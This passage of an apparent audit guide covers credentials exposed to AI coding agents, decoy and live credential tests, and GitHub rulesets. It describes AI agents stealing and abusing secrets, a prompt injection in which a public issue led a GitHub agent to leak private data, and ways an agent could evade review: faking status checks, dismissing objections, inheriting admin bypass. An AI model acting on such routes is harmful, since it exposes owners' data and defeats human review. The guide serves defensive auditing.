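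Many organisations start with a rule that tells the agent not to open certain files. In Claude Code, a rule that blocks the file-reading tool does not block shell commands. jankovd points out in *Claude Code can read your plaintext secrets* that a developer would have to list every command that can display a file to block them all. jankovd also quotes Anthropic's documentation, which describes a sandbox in which the operating system limits the files and network addresses that shell commands can reach. The sandbox is much harder to get around than a list of forbidden commands, but the auditor still has to test the file-reading tool separately.

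Moving passwords into environment variables or a password vault has a similar weakness. Variables keep the password out of a saved command, which is why Apiiro recommends them, but the agent can usually print them, as it did in the NordLayer case. If a session can run the command that fetches a password from the vault, that password belongs on the list too.

**Short-lived tokens** limit how long a stolen credential is useful. A token service issues each token for one session or job, limits its access to what the task needs, and sets it to expire within minutes or hours. In Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025*, GitGuardian recommends workload identity federation, in which a cloud provider accepts signed proof of which job is running, so nobody has to store a permanent key. The agent can still read the token and misuse it before it expires. The design also fails if the agent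 can reach a permanent credential and use it to request new tokens.

The auditor should ask for the token service's maximum lifetime setting and its log of tokens issued during the trailing period. The log should show a new token for each session, with a scope that fits the task. On Amazon's cloud, a key's identifier starts with `AKIA` if the key is long-term and `ASIA` if it is temporary.

**A credential proxy** keeps credentials outside the agent's environment. The agent sends a request to the proxy without a password, and the proxy adds the password and forwards the request to the database or other service. An attacker who copies everything in the session gets no password. The agent can still do anything the proxy allows, so a proxy that accepts every database command doesn't protect the data.

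The organisation can show that a proxy is in use by exporting the proxy's list of permitted destinations and operations. The auditor compares this list with the database's own log, where connections under the proxy's account should come only from the proxy's address. A connection from a developer's laptop means another copy of the password exists. The search script should find no copy of the password inside the agent's environment, including in error messages the proxy returned.

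**Removing credentials before the agent starts** is often the easiest option. A launch script gives the agent only a short list of approved variables and a copy of the project without its credential files. Docker Sandboxes can also do this, and they isolate the agent from the rest of the computer. *GitGuardian's Mixin Kit extends Docker Sandboxes for safer AI coding* (McDaniel, 2026) describes an add-on from McDaniel's employer that also scans prompts, tool actions and outputs for credentials. Scanning is a useful second layer, but an auditor should test it with both an ordinary password and a vendor token.

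The evidence that credentials have been removed from the agent's reach is the launch configuration, its change history, and a list of the variable names and shared folders visible inside a running session. The auditor should take this list from a session that a developer started in the normal way. A demonstration on a clean machine shows only that the design can work, and a developer who finds the launch script inconvenient may start the agent without it.

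These designs work best together. An agent that fixes code can often do without production passwords, use a short-lived token to push its commits, and reach a test database through a proxy. The organisation still needs to rotate any credentials that earlier sessions could read, because these designs don't affect existing copies.

### A worked credential list

In this invented example, a company runs a terminal agent on the laptop of a developer who maintains its invoice software. The company's list of credentials has two entries, the code-hosting token and the test database password, and its scanner reports no leaks. On 30 November the auditor watches the developer's colleague run the search script under the agent's account, and the script finds six credentials.

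| Credential | Where it was | Scope | Expiry | Owner | Last rotation | Live test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice database password | Saved approval and two session records | Read and change all customer invoices | None | None named | March 2024 | Yes, first |
| Code-hosting token | Environment variable | Write to all 85 repositories | 12 January | The developer | 14 October | Yes |
| Ticket system token | MCP settings | Read every ticket | None | A contractor who left in June | Unknown | Yes |
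| Payment provider key | Git history | Issue refunds | None | Head of payments | Company says it revoked the key in 2025 | Yes, to confirm that it fails |
| Cloud login | Login cache | Read build logs | 8 hours | The developer | That morning | Yes, after it expires |
| Test database password | `.env` file | Invented customers on this laptop | None | Payments team | Never | No |

The four credentials missing from the company's list are exceptions. The invoice database password is the most serious, because it gives access to real customer data, never expires and has no owner who would notice its misuse. The company should replace it that day without waiting for the live test. The test can then show whether the old password still works anywhere.

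The code-hosting token has an owner and an expiry date, but the developer works on only four of the 85 repositories. A live test would show whether anyone notices when the token is used from an unfamiliar place. The ticket system token is read-only, but it can still reveal passwords that colleagues paste into tickets when they need help quickly. GitGuardian found that about 28% of the leaks it recorded in 2025 began entirely outside code repositories, in tools such as Slack and Jira, so this token may lead to credentials that the search missed.

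One harmless request is enough to test the payment provider key, and the provider should refuse it. The cloud login needs to be checked the next morning to confirm that the saved login no longer works and that nothing in the cache can renew it. The test database password doesn't need a live test as long as its hash differs from those of all the other credentials on the list. If its hash matches that of the invoice database password, the two databases share a password, and the `.env` file also gives access to customer data.

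## The live credential compromise test

A credential list shows only what a thief could take from an agent's session. In a live credential compromise test, the auditor acts as the thief, within agreed limits, to find out what someone holding an agent's credential could do, who would notice, and how soon the credential would stop working.

Attackers already run part of this test. In late 2026, Amazon's decoy servers captured the working instructions of AI agents that were stealing credentials. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that one campaign's operators told their agents to grade every stolen credential by whether it worked and what it could reach. Owners are often slower to check. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and 64% still worked.

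The auditor first plants decoy credentials on the agent's machine to see which ones an ordinary session picks up and where it sends them. The auditor then takes one real credential with limited permissions to an unrelated machine and uses it there. This second step needs a real credential because decoys don't give access to anything.

### Authorisation and stop conditions

Without written permission, using the real credential is simply unauthorised access. Someone responsible for the affected systems has to sign the authorisation, and the company should check whether its cloud provider or code host requires notice of security tests. The document should include:

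- the label of each credential and the services where the auditor may use it
- the network address of the outside machine
- the exact requests the auditor may make, and a test repository with nothing of value in it for any writes
- a range of dates and a maximum duration
- the names of the two or three people who know about the test, and a phone number that one of them will always answer

The auditor stops immediately if a reply contains customer data, a write lands outside the test repository, a service slows down, or the credential has permissions that nobody listed. The auditor also stops if there are signs of a real intruder, because responders shouldn't have to separate the intruder's activity from the test.

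The security team shouldn't know about the test in advance, so they may treat it as a real theft. Someone who does know should be able to see what they are doing and step in before the team shuts down a production system or calls the police. That person should not hint that an alert deserves attention.

### A different decoy in each location

A decoy credential grants no real access and raises an alert when someone uses it. Each location needs its own decoy, so that if one turns up in a commit, the auditor knows which file it came from.

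| Where the auditor plants the decoy | What its appearance in a session suggests |
|---|---|
| `.env` file in the project | The agent opened the file, or ran a program that printed its contents |
| Environment variable | The agent or one of its programs printed the variables |
| Saved command approvals | The agent can read its own settings as text |
| MCP settings | Keys for outside tools can enter the session |
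| Agent memory file | The software may load old notes into every new session |
| Earlier commit on a side branch | The agent searched the project's history |
| A neighbouring project's folder | The session can read beyond its own project |

Memory files are easy to forget, but Cybernews reported that Apiiro found real credentials in them and in chat transcripts. The auditor records each decoy's exact text, where it is and when it was planted, and keeps this record off the machine under test. The decoy in the project's history should stay in the local copy, because pushing it would spread it to colleagues' machines.

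Decoys are good at catching attempts to use stolen credentials. @IT's *偵察から特権奪取まで「わずか数分」 ARTEXのアーキテクチャを“完全解剖”*, which summarizes an analysis Microsoft published on 25 November, reports that decoys reduced attack traffic and detected attacks very accurately. GitGuardian, which sells decoy credentials, recommends putting them beside real ones on developers' machines.

A decoy doesn't raise an alert when an agent only reads it. If the agent copies a file containing a decoy into its conversation with the model, the decoy goes to the vendor without triggering an alert. The auditor therefore can't treat the absence of alerts as a pass, and has to search for the decoys after the session. It also helps to use a spare decoy beforehand to confirm that alerts arrive.

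### An ordinary task on a machine the auditor chooses

The auditor should choose the time of the test and draw the laptop at random from the inventory, because an organisation that picks the laptop will tend to pick a tidy one. To avoid revealing which laptop will be tested, the company can use its device management software to plant decoys on, say, six laptops a week ahead, and the auditor can draw one of the six on the day. If there is time for several tests, at least one should take place at night or at a weekend.

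The laptop's usual developer then gives the agent a task from the team's normal backlog, with the usual settings, including auto-accept if that is how the developer works. The instruction shouldn't mention credentials. A task that involves a database is a good choice because the agent has a legitimate reason to look at configuration files. Afterwards the auditor searches for every decoy in three places:

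1. The session record, including the output of commands.
2. The data sent to the model. A company that routes model traffic through its own gateway can log this there. Otherwise the auditor may need the vendor's copy.
3. Every commit and branch from the session, along with commit messages and the text of any pull request.

If a decoy reached the model but doesn't appear in the session record, the record is incomplete, which weakens other tests that rely on it. A decoy that appears in the session record but in no commit may still have left the company, since tool results normally go to the model. If no decoy appears anywhere, the auditor can conclude only that this session didn't expose one, and another task might.

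GitGuardian ran a controlled test of how readily an agent looks for credentials. Its researchers used ARTEX, an open-source security testing tool in which AI agents plan and carry out steps towards an operator's goal. They put nine credentials in a simulated GitHub repository, spread across configuration files, old commits and side branches. In some runs they asked the agent to find leaked credentials, and in others they asked only for a review of the repository's security. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, an article written from GitGuardian's point of view, reports that the agent found eight of the nine in every run in which it investigated, including a key that had been deleted one commit after it was added. The agent started searching within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt didn't mention credentials.

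This result is a good reason to put a decoy in the project's history, but it doesn't show that a coding agent would find eight of nine credentials while fixing an invoice export. ARTEX is designed for attacks, and even the vaguer prompts asked about security. The count excludes runs in which the agent didn't investigate, and the repository was a simulation. The 6 to 13 seconds measure how long the agent took to start searching, not how long it took to find everything. The model declined to use the credentials, so the test doesn't show what happens after discovery. GitGuardian has a commercial interest in the finding.

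### One real credential on an outside machine

For the second part, the auditor uses a credential in the agent's environment, chosen because it can do little damage. At the invoice company from the previous section, the code-hosting token can write to all 85 repositories, which is too much access for a live test. The company should replace it with a token that can read the developer's four repositories and write only to a test repository. It should issue the new token to the same account by its usual process, so that any monitoring treats both tokens alike. The auditor should still report the old token's excessive scope as a finding.

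The outside machine needs a clean installation, no saved logins and no connection to the company's network. The auditor makes three attempts at the same harmless request:

- From inside the agent's environment with the token, the request should succeed. If it fails, the token may have expired, and a refusal elsewhere would prove nothing.
- From the outside machine without the token, the request should fail. If it succeeds, the information is public and the request is no use as a test.
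- The third attempt is from the outside machine with the token. This is the actual test, and its time is the moment of first use.

If the token works outside, the auditor makes read-only requests to list its powers: which account it belongs to, what permissions it has and which repositories it can see. Names and counts are enough, so there is no need to open files. The auditor compares the answers with the credential list and stops if there are unexpected powers. To confirm that write access is real, the auditor adds one clearly marked file to the test repository. (Attempts to push to a protected branch are part of the ruleset test.)

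The auditor then repeats the harmless read once a minute. The organisation's staff have to notice the activity and revoke the token by their normal process. Once they report that the token is revoked, the auditor tries it again from the outside machine. If the token was exchanged for a temporary login earlier in the test, the auditor tries that login too, because some services keep such logins valid until they expire, even after the token is revoked.

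A report that staff have dealt with a theft doesn't show that the stolen credential has stopped working, so this last attempt matters, though it is easy to skip. In 2026 an attacker compromised 73 of Microsoft's own GitHub repositories, allegedly with credentials stolen about a month earlier. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* reports that Microsoft quickly removed the malicious packages from the first attack but seems never to have replaced the credentials.

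To clean up, the auditor first removes every decoy listed in the register, including copies that the agent wrote into memory files or session backups, and the company disables the accounts behind the decoys. Someone then deletes the test file and checks the logs for new keys, accounts or permissions created with the real credential. After that, the security team is told that the event was a test and closes its case. Session records that contain decoys are evidence and should be kept unchanged, with a note so that nobody later mistakes the decoys for a real leak.

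### The response clocks

The auditor records five timestamps, taking each from the system that can measure it most reliably. The timestamps below come from an invented test of the narrower token on a Tuesday afternoon.

| Event | What counts | Source of the time | Invented time | Minutes since the previous event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First use | The first successful request from outside | Code host's log | 14:02 | – |
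| Alert | A warning reaches a place where staff are supposed to look | Alerting system | 14:09 | 7 |
| Human response | A person starts to investigate or contain the problem | Case notes and messages | 14:31 | 22 |
| Revocation | Staff cancel the token | Code host's log | 14:52 | 21 |
| Confirmed failure | The service refuses the auditor's request | Outside machine | 14:55 | 3 |

Exposure runs from the token's first use until it is confirmed to have stopped working, which was 53 minutes in this case. An automatic acknowledgement at 14:10 wouldn't count as a human response. The token still worked at 14:54, two minutes after staff had revoked it, so relying on the code host's revocation log alone would have understated the exposure. Before the test, the auditor should check that the systems' clocks agree, since a difference of a few minutes could make the alert appear to come before the first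 use.

The attack Microsoft disclosed in November 2026 is a demanding comparison for this test. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX to search GitHub for application secrets, which programs use to log in to other services. In one case, an agent found a secret in public code and used it to sign in to a company's account. Five minutes after starting its search, it began taking data from Azure Key Vault, a cloud store for passwords and keys. Help Net Security adds that some of the agent's requests failed because they used the wrong interface version, and that the agent corrected the mistake and succeeded about 28 seconds later.

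If an attacker took five minutes from first using the token to reach the invented company's data, they would start copying it at 14:07, two minutes before the alert. With the developer's usual token, they could have spent the 48 minutes until 14:55 copying from any of the 85 repositories. An attacker who already held the token could be faster, because Microsoft's five minutes also included the search and the sign-in.

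An analyst who revoked the token as soon as the alert arrived would still have been too late to prevent all loss. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late*, an opinion piece, makes a similar point about security teams that aim to answer alerts within five minutes, and argues that systems should refuse unauthorised access before anyone has identified a threat. Blocking access in advance is the right priority for a vault, where an attacker may need only a few seconds to read a critical password. For large repositories, a quick response still helps because it limits how much an attacker can copy.

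Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) stresses that the five-minute figure comes from a single observed case and isn't an average, so auditors should not use it as a pass mark. Sources also differ on whether that agent ran on ARTEX, though the comparison doesn't depend on this. Help Net Security places the case in an ARTEX campaign, while Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says Microsoft attributed it only to agentic software in general.

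Microsoft has since described another fast intrusion, in which attackers queried an internet provider's customer records seven minutes after the first detected activity. Infosecurity Magazine's *CyberStrikeAI Used to Compromise ISP and Access Customer Data* notes that AI assisted parts of the operation, but that the evidence doesn't establish full autonomy. Two cases are too few to establish a typical speed, but they suggest that a company that needs an hour to revoke a token can't rely on revocation alone.

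### Four outcomes

The auditor gives each credential one of four grades.

**Unreachable** means nothing available to the session can read the credential. To give this grade, the auditor needs to see that the decoy doesn't appear during an ordinary task and that each of the agent's tools refuses to read the harmless text file used in the credential search.

**Reachable but useless elsewhere** means that the credential works in the agent's environment but not on the outside machine, perhaps because the service accepts it only from the company's network addresses. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* gives a second-hand account of an incident in which attackers had a token with no address restrictions or rate limits, linked to a compromised build environment. Investigators at Cloudflare saw about 400 requests to copy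 databases within an hour but didn't confirm that any succeeded.

This grade is better than the two below it but isn't a full pass, because an attacker who controls a machine inside the company can use the credential from there. Google's investigators saw an attacker do this from a victim's cloud systems, so that the requests came from legitimate addresses, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*.

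**Usable and detected** means that the credential worked outside and that staff noticed and stopped it before a deadline set in advance. An alert that nobody opened before the deadline doesn't qualify. The report should give the five times with this grade, because detection could have taken four minutes or 23 hours.

**Usable and undetected** is the worst grade, and real cases can last for weeks. Biometric Update describes an attacker who obtained a model provider's API key from an exposed agent dashboard at METR, an AI research organisation, and used it for about three weeks. METR estimated that the credits consumed would have been worth about $600,000. The damage can be large even when someone revokes a credential within a day. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* (2026) reports that a network of hijacked machines made millions of model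 calls in about 24 hours before the leaked credentials stopped working.

In the invented company, the code-hosting token is graded usable and detected, with 53 minutes of exposure. The auditor also tests the ticket system token at 22:00 on a Saturday, requesting only the number of open tickets. The request succeeds, and the ticket system emails a warning to the token's owner, the contractor who left in June. Nobody has reacted by 22:00 on Sunday, so this token is graded usable and undetected. The auditor can still measure how long revocation takes by telling the security team which token to cancel and timing them from that point. It takes them three hours, mostly because nobody knows who administers the ticket system.

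The auditor needs to make only one harmless attempt to use each credential that the company believes no longer works. If any of them works, the auditor stops there and tells the company immediately.

A quiet test can miss alarms that a noisy attack would trigger. Microsoft observed a campaign in which a group produced more than 151,000 failed sign-ins, peaking at 2,900 a minute, and Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) describes rapid bursts of requests as typical of ARTEX. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also found such tools easier to detect because of their heavy traffic, but warned that future ones may be stealthier. An auditor's single valid request doesn't create that kind of traffic. If that request goes unnoticed, the auditor can follow it with a faster series of harmless reads, at a rate the authorisation permits, and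 report the two results separately. The quiet result still matters because a thief with a working credential doesn't need to guess passwords.

### Misuse without a stolen credential

This test starts when a credential leaves the agent's environment, so it misses attacks in which an agent misuses access it already has. GitGuardian describes one such attack, GitLost, which Noma Labs disclosed in July 2026. Text in a public issue led a GitHub agent to post data from a private repository in a public comment. The agent needed only its own access, so no request came from an unfamiliar machine and no decoy would have raised an alert.

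An organisation could therefore get good grades for all its credentials and still be exposed to this kind of attack. To check for it, the auditor compares what the agent can read with what its tasks require. The auditor can put a harmless marked file in a private repository that the task doesn't involve, then openly ask the agent to read it. If the agent succeeds, it has more access than it needs, and anyone who can influence its instructions may be able to exploit that access. The auditor should start with agents that process text from outsiders.

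### Objections to live tests

People responsible for production systems have good reason to be nervous about live tests. In May 2026 Irregular, a testing company, ran a security test in which Google's Gemini model broke into three real companies. SC Media's commentary *Gemini hacked three companies* reports that the model used working credentials from public repositories in two of the cases and guessed a password in the third. Irregular got similar results with models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI.

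In those tests, an AI model decided what to do next. In the procedure above, a person makes each request from a fixed list, using one named credential, and the agent does only ordinary work. This removes most of the danger, but a read request can still return personal data unexpectedly, and revoking a token can break a program that nobody knew depended on it.

Using a limited token reduces that last risk but also makes the test easier than responding to a real theft. Staff can immediately cancel a token that nothing else uses, but Help Net Security points out that teams need to know which applications depend on a credential before they replace it. So 53 minutes is probably a minimum for a production password. The auditor can estimate the extra time by timing the team as it lists every program that uses the invoice database password.

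Some organisations won't have any credential that is safe enough for the second part, and the auditor should then skip it. The auditor can still run the decoy test and try harmless reads with each tool, but should record that nobody has tested detection or revocation.

A rehearsed demonstration proves little, so the auditor chooses the machine and the time, and the security team doesn't know about the test. The auditor should also check when someone last changed the alert rule. If an engineer created it two days after the audit notice, the test shows that the rule works now but provides little evidence about the trailing period.

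Even an unannounced test is only one trial. If an organisation passes all *n* of *n* independent tests, the results are still consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). That is 95% after one pass, 63% after three and 26% after ten. The calculation matters more for human response, which depends on who is on duty and how busy they are, than for an automatic address restriction. A failure is more informative than a pass because it shows that the control can fail.

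Few organisations will agree to ten live tests, but most will have handled real alerts. The auditor should ask for every alert about a leaked or misused credential in the trailing period, with the times of the alert, the human response and the revocation. If real cases typically took nine hours (an invented figure) and the test took 53 minutes, the auditor should find out why, since the team may have improved or may have recognised the test. Until the organisation can explain the difference, nine hours is the better estimate of how long a stolen credential would keep working.

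## Rulesets and the actors allowed to bypass them

In the live test, the auditor used the agent's token to write one marked file to a test repository. The rulesets that protect the product's code mainly determine whether a token like that could also change the company's product. Organisations usually share these rules readily, but an auditor can't tell whom they restrict without the list of bypass actors. If an agent is on that list, or works under the account of someone who is, the rules may not restrict it at all.

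For every repository in scope, the auditor should request:

- each ruleset that applies to it, with its bypass list
- the history of changes to those rulesets over the trailing period
- the record of bypasses over the same period
- the reason, owner and expiry date for each bypass actor

### How GitHub applies a ruleset

A GitHub ruleset covers certain branches or tags, has an enforcement state, and contains rules and a bypass list. When someone pushes to a branch or tries to merge a pull request into it, GitHub checks the action against every active ruleset that covers the branch. If a rule fails, GitHub refuses the action unless the actor may bypass the ruleset that contains the rule.

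Administrators choose which branches a ruleset covers by name or by pattern, and patterns can miss branches. GitHub's *Creating rulesets for a repository* explains that the `*` in `qa/*` doesn't match a further slash, so the pattern misses a branch called `qa/foo/bar`. A company that protects `release/*` may therefore have no rules on `release/2026/november`. The auditor should ask which branches the company builds its releases from and check each one by name.

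A ruleset's enforcement state is `active`, `disabled` or `evaluate`. In the `evaluate` state, GitHub records which actions would have failed but doesn't block them. This is a sensible way to try out a rule before it affects developers, but a team can easily leave a ruleset in this state for months and assume that it works.

A repository can also inherit rulesets from its organisation or enterprise. According to GitHub's *About rulesets*, the rules from all levels apply together, and where two rulesets define the same rule differently, the stricter version applies. Each ruleset has its own bypass list, so an actor who can bypass the repository's rules should still have to follow the organisation's. Inherited rulesets are also harder for a team to weaken, because nobody can edit an organisation's ruleset from the repository's settings (GitHub, *Managing rulesets for a repository*).

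GitHub allows up to 75 rulesets in a repository and another 75 across the organisation, so the auditor needs a quick way to find the rules that apply to a given branch. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for rules* describes a request that returns all the active rules for one branch, whichever level they come from. The reply leaves out rules from rulesets in the disabled and evaluate states. If the company relies on a ruleset and none of its rules appear in the reply, the auditor should ask why.

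Many repositories also have older branch protection rules, which GitHub enforces alongside rulesets. Kaschimer (2026), in *GitHub Branch Protection Rules vs. Rulesets*, warns that repository administrators can bypass every branch protection rule by default. An administrator could push straight to the main branch of a repository that appears to require reviews. The auditor should request the branch protection settings separately and check whether they apply to administrators.

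### An annotated export

The export below is invented and leaves out some fields. It comes from the invoice software's repository at the company whose token the auditor tested.

```json
{
  "name": "Protect main",
  "target": "branch",
  "source_type": "Repository",
  "enforcement": "active",
  "conditions": {
    "ref_name": { "include": ["refs/heads/main"], "exclude": [] }
  },
  "bypass_actors": [
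    { "actor_id": 5, "actor_type": "RepositoryRole", "bypass_mode": "always" },
    { "actor_id": 4821, "actor_type": "Integration", "bypass_mode": "exempt" }
  ],
  "rules": [
    { "type": "pull_request",
      "parameters": {
        "required_approving_review_count": 1,
        "require_last_push_approval": false,
        "dismiss_stale_reviews_on_push": false,
        "require_code_owner_review": true } },
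    { "type": "required_status_checks",
      "parameters": {
        "required_status_checks": [ { "context": "unit-tests" } ] } }
  ],
  "updated_at": "2026-11-16T08:10:00Z"
}
```

| Field | What it means here | What the auditor should check |
|---|---|---|
| `conditions` | The rules cover only `main` | Whether releases come from other branches |
| `enforcement` | GitHub enforces the rules now | Whether it did so throughout the trailing period |
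| `bypass_actors` | Repository administrators and one application can skip every rule in the export | Who they are, and whether agents use their accounts |
| `required_approving_review_count` | A pull request needs one approval | Whether an AI reviewer can give it |
| `require_last_push_approval` | The last person to push may also be the one who approves | Whether developers add commits to agents' pull requests and then approve them |
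| `dismiss_stale_reviews_on_push` | An approval still counts after new commits | Whether agents push after approval |
| `require_code_owner_review` | Files with a designated owner need an owner's approval | Which files have no owner |
| `required_status_checks` | A check called `unit-tests` has to pass | Which application may report the result |
| `updated_at` | Someone changed the ruleset on 16 November | What changed |

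With both settings at `false`, a colleague could approve an agent's pull request on Monday, the agent could push another commit on Tuesday, and someone could then merge the pull request without anyone having read the new commit. According to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, turning on either setting would help. Dismissing stale approvals cancels an approval once the change differs from what the reviewer saw. Requiring approval of the last push keeps old approvals, but someone other than the last person to push has to approve the latest version. GitHub considers dismissal safer for teams that worry about content added after an approval. Teams with coding agents probably should worry, because agents often keep working on a pull request after it is open. For example, GitHub advertises Agent Merge, in which Copilot watches a pull request and fixes failing workflows and merge conflicts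 that block it.

Anyone with write access can set the result of a status check unless the ruleset accepts results from only one application. The export would identify that application in an `integration_id` field, but the entry for `unit-tests` has no such field. An agent with a suitable token could therefore report `unit-tests` as passed without running any tests.

An agent with write access may also be able to remove a person's objection. A reviewer who requests changes blocks the merge, but if that reviewer isn't available, GitHub lets anyone with write access dismiss the review. In July, GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* (2026) announced a setting that limits dismissal to chosen people, teams and applications. The matching field is `dismissal_restriction`, according to the self-hosted edition of GitHub's *REST API endpoints for rules*. An export without this field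 provides no evidence that dismissal is restricted.

Code-owner review depends on a separate file that assigns owners to parts of the code, and the auditor should request that file too. If part of the code has several owners, approval from one of them is enough. GitHub also lets administrators add teams as reviewers for certain files, but if the minimum number of approvals is set to zero, the team sees the pull request but doesn't have to approve it.

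### Approvals that may not come from a colleague

Copilot's approval, as well as a person's, can count towards the required number of approvals. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced this option in September 2026, when it was in public preview. The option is off by default. Enterprise and organisation administrators can permit or forbid it, and repository administrators can choose which file paths Copilot may approve.

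A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests by bots, including Copilot's own cloud agent. One GitHub product might therefore write a change and another approve it, with no person involved. Neither announcement states whether the approval counts when Copilot also wrote the change, so the auditor should try it in a test repository. The auditor should also request the approval setting at every level and a list of merged pull requests that only Copilot approved.

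The `copilot_code_review` rule automatically requests a review from Copilot, but only if the author has access to the feature and hasn't used up a quota. It doesn't require anyone to approve the pull request, though it can be mistaken for a rule that does.

The person who instructed the agent is another doubtful reviewer. If a developer asks Copilot to create a pull request, the developer can approve it, but GitHub doesn't count that approval towards the required number. GitHub documents this restriction for its own agent. When another vendor's agent opens a pull request as an application, the developer who instructed it may be able to approve it alone. A terminal agent that uses the developer's account doesn't create this problem, because GitHub treats the developer as the author and authors can't approve their own pull requests. Giving an agent its own identity makes its work easier to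 trace but can weaken review unless the company adds a rule about who may approve.

### A missing bypass list

According to GitHub's overview of rulesets, anyone with read access to a repository can view its active rulesets, so auditors can review protections without administrator access. However, to avoid leaking sensitive information, the API returns `bypass_actors` only to a requester with write access to the ruleset. An auditor with only read access gets a file without that field and could easily conclude that nobody can bypass the rules, but the missing field is not evidence either way. An empty list returned to a requester with write access is evidence that there are no bypass actors.

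Administrators can also download a ruleset from its history page on the website, but GitHub's *Managing rulesets for repositories in your organization* states that the file excludes the bypass list. GitHub's *Managing code rulesets for repositories in your enterprise* describes the same exclusion for enterprise rulesets. A repository administrator who uses the API may also get an incomplete file for an inherited ruleset, because they may not have permission to edit it.

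The auditor can solve this by watching an organisation owner run the API request and comparing the result with the bypass section of the settings page. The auditor shouldn't ask for write access instead, because it would let them change the control under test.

The bypass list gives actors' types and numbers but few names. A guide to the format hosted by Mintlify lists repository roles, teams, GitHub applications (called `Integration`) and organisation administrators. Rust Digger's *RepositoryRulesetBypassActor*, a copy of GitHub's description of the format, also includes deploy keys, which give a machine access to a repository. A deploy-key entry has no number, so the auditor can't tell from the export which key it refers to and should list every deploy key with write access.

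The auditor then has to turn each entry into a list of accounts. In the invented export, role 5 is the repository administrator role, which seven people hold. If an eighth person is given the role, the ruleset's history won't show it, because the entry doesn't change. The same applies to teams. The auditor therefore needs the current members of every role and team on the list, and the audit log of who joined or left during the period.

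### Bypass, exemption and borrowed accounts

A bypass actor in `always` mode can push directly to the branch or merge without meeting the rules. In `pull_request` mode, the actor has to open a pull request first but can then merge it without a review. The second mode is better for emergencies because it still leaves a clear trail in the pull request and the audit log.

GitHub later added a mode called `exempt`. GitHub describes an ordinary bypass as a "break glass" action that "generates prominent audit signals", whereas an exemption "silently skips enforcement". It recommends exemptions for trusted, high-volume automation and for migrations. An administrator could reasonably consider a coding agent trusted, high-volume automation and exempt it without realising how much evidence will be lost.

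Some exemptions have a good reason. Mergify sells a merge queue, a service that tests approved changes and merges them in order. Mergify (2025) tells customers they can use the exempt mode to keep a ruleset's conditions out of the queue's own conditions. The queue's settings then determine what it merges, so the auditor should read them and check whether an agent can edit them.

The bypass list may also let agents it doesn't name bypass the ruleset. A terminal agent that pushes with an administrator's credential will normally inherit the administrator's bypass. If three of the seven administrators in the example run the terminal agent, three agents can probably push to `main` without a review. A company can also grant bypass to everyone with the write role. Most coding agents need write access to push their branches, so that entry would let nearly all of them bypass the ruleset.

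An agent that pushes from the command line may bypass a rule without anyone choosing to, whereas people using GitHub's website have to choose the bypass. The simplest remedy is for administrators to run agents from an ordinary account and keep the privileged one for emergencies. The auditor can check this by comparing the accounts used in agent sessions with the expanded bypass list.

### Exceptions that outlive their reason

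Companies usually add a bypass actor to solve an immediate problem, and nothing breaks if they forget to remove it. For example, in November 2025, GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* explained that the agent couldn't comply with some rules, such as a requirement for signed commits. GitHub automatically disabled the agent in repositories with such rules, but administrators could now add it to the bypass list to use it there.

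GitHub announced in *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (April 2026) that the agent now signs every commit and works in repositories that require signatures. A company that had added the agent to a bypass list because it couldn't meet that requirement no longer needed the exception, but the agent would stay on the list until someone removed it.

Such an entry can exempt the agent from more rules than the company intended, because a bypass applies to a whole ruleset. If the company put the signature rule and the review rule in the same ruleset, the agent can bypass both. The agent's own limits reduce the danger. Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* explains that Copilot's cloud agent works on a separate branch and doesn't merge its changes. But the company would then be relying on the vendor's limits while claiming to rely on a ruleset. Before removing the entry, the company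 should check that the agent doesn't need it for another rule, such as a required format for commit messages.

An export contains each actor's type, number and bypass mode, but not the reason for the entry. The company has to keep that information elsewhere. For the invoice repository, a complete register might look like this:

| Actor and mode | Reason | Owner | Expiry | Auditor's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
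| Repository administrators, `always` | Emergency fixes | Head of platform | None | Too broad, because three of the seven run an agent from the same account |
| Merge queue, `exempt` | Merges changes that have passed its tests | Build team | 1 March | Acceptable if agents can't edit the queue's settings |
| Copilot cloud agent, `always` (from an organisation ruleset) | Could not sign commits | An engineer who left in May | None | Out of date since April |

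If the company writes the register only after the audit request arrives, the reasons may be guesses. The auditor can compare each reason with the date the entry first appeared in the ruleset's history. If an entry dates from February 2026 and the stated reason is an incident in June of that year, the reason was clearly invented later.

### Settings that weaken a ruleset from outside

A ruleset on `main` doesn't control what happens on the agent's own branch before a merge. This matters most for workflows, GitHub's name for build pipeline jobs, because they may have access to secrets. By default, GitHub treats Copilot's cloud agent like an outside contributor and runs no workflows on its changes until a person approves them. In March 2026, GitHub gave repository administrators the option to skip this approval so that developers get test results sooner (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot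 coding agent Actions workflows*).

With the approval switched off, an agent could change a test script and push it, and GitHub would run the new script before anyone had read it. GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. If one of those secrets is the key of an application on the bypass list, the code could use that key to change `main` despite the review rule.

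The setting is called "Require approval for workflow runs" and is in each repository's Copilot settings, so a ruleset export doesn't include it. The auditor needs its value and the dates of any changes for every repository where the cloud agent works. By default, the agent's code also gets security checks and a second opinion from Copilot's reviewer, but administrators can turn both off on the same page.

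A push ruleset can limit the damage because, unlike a branch ruleset, it covers every push to a private or internal repository and its copies, and can block changes to chosen files. GitHub recommends using rulesets to restrict changes to the files that configure agents. The auditor should look for a restriction on those files and on `.github/workflows/`, which holds the workflow definitions. Neither restriction would stop the agent from changing a test script in another folder, so a company that relies on them should keep the approval on.

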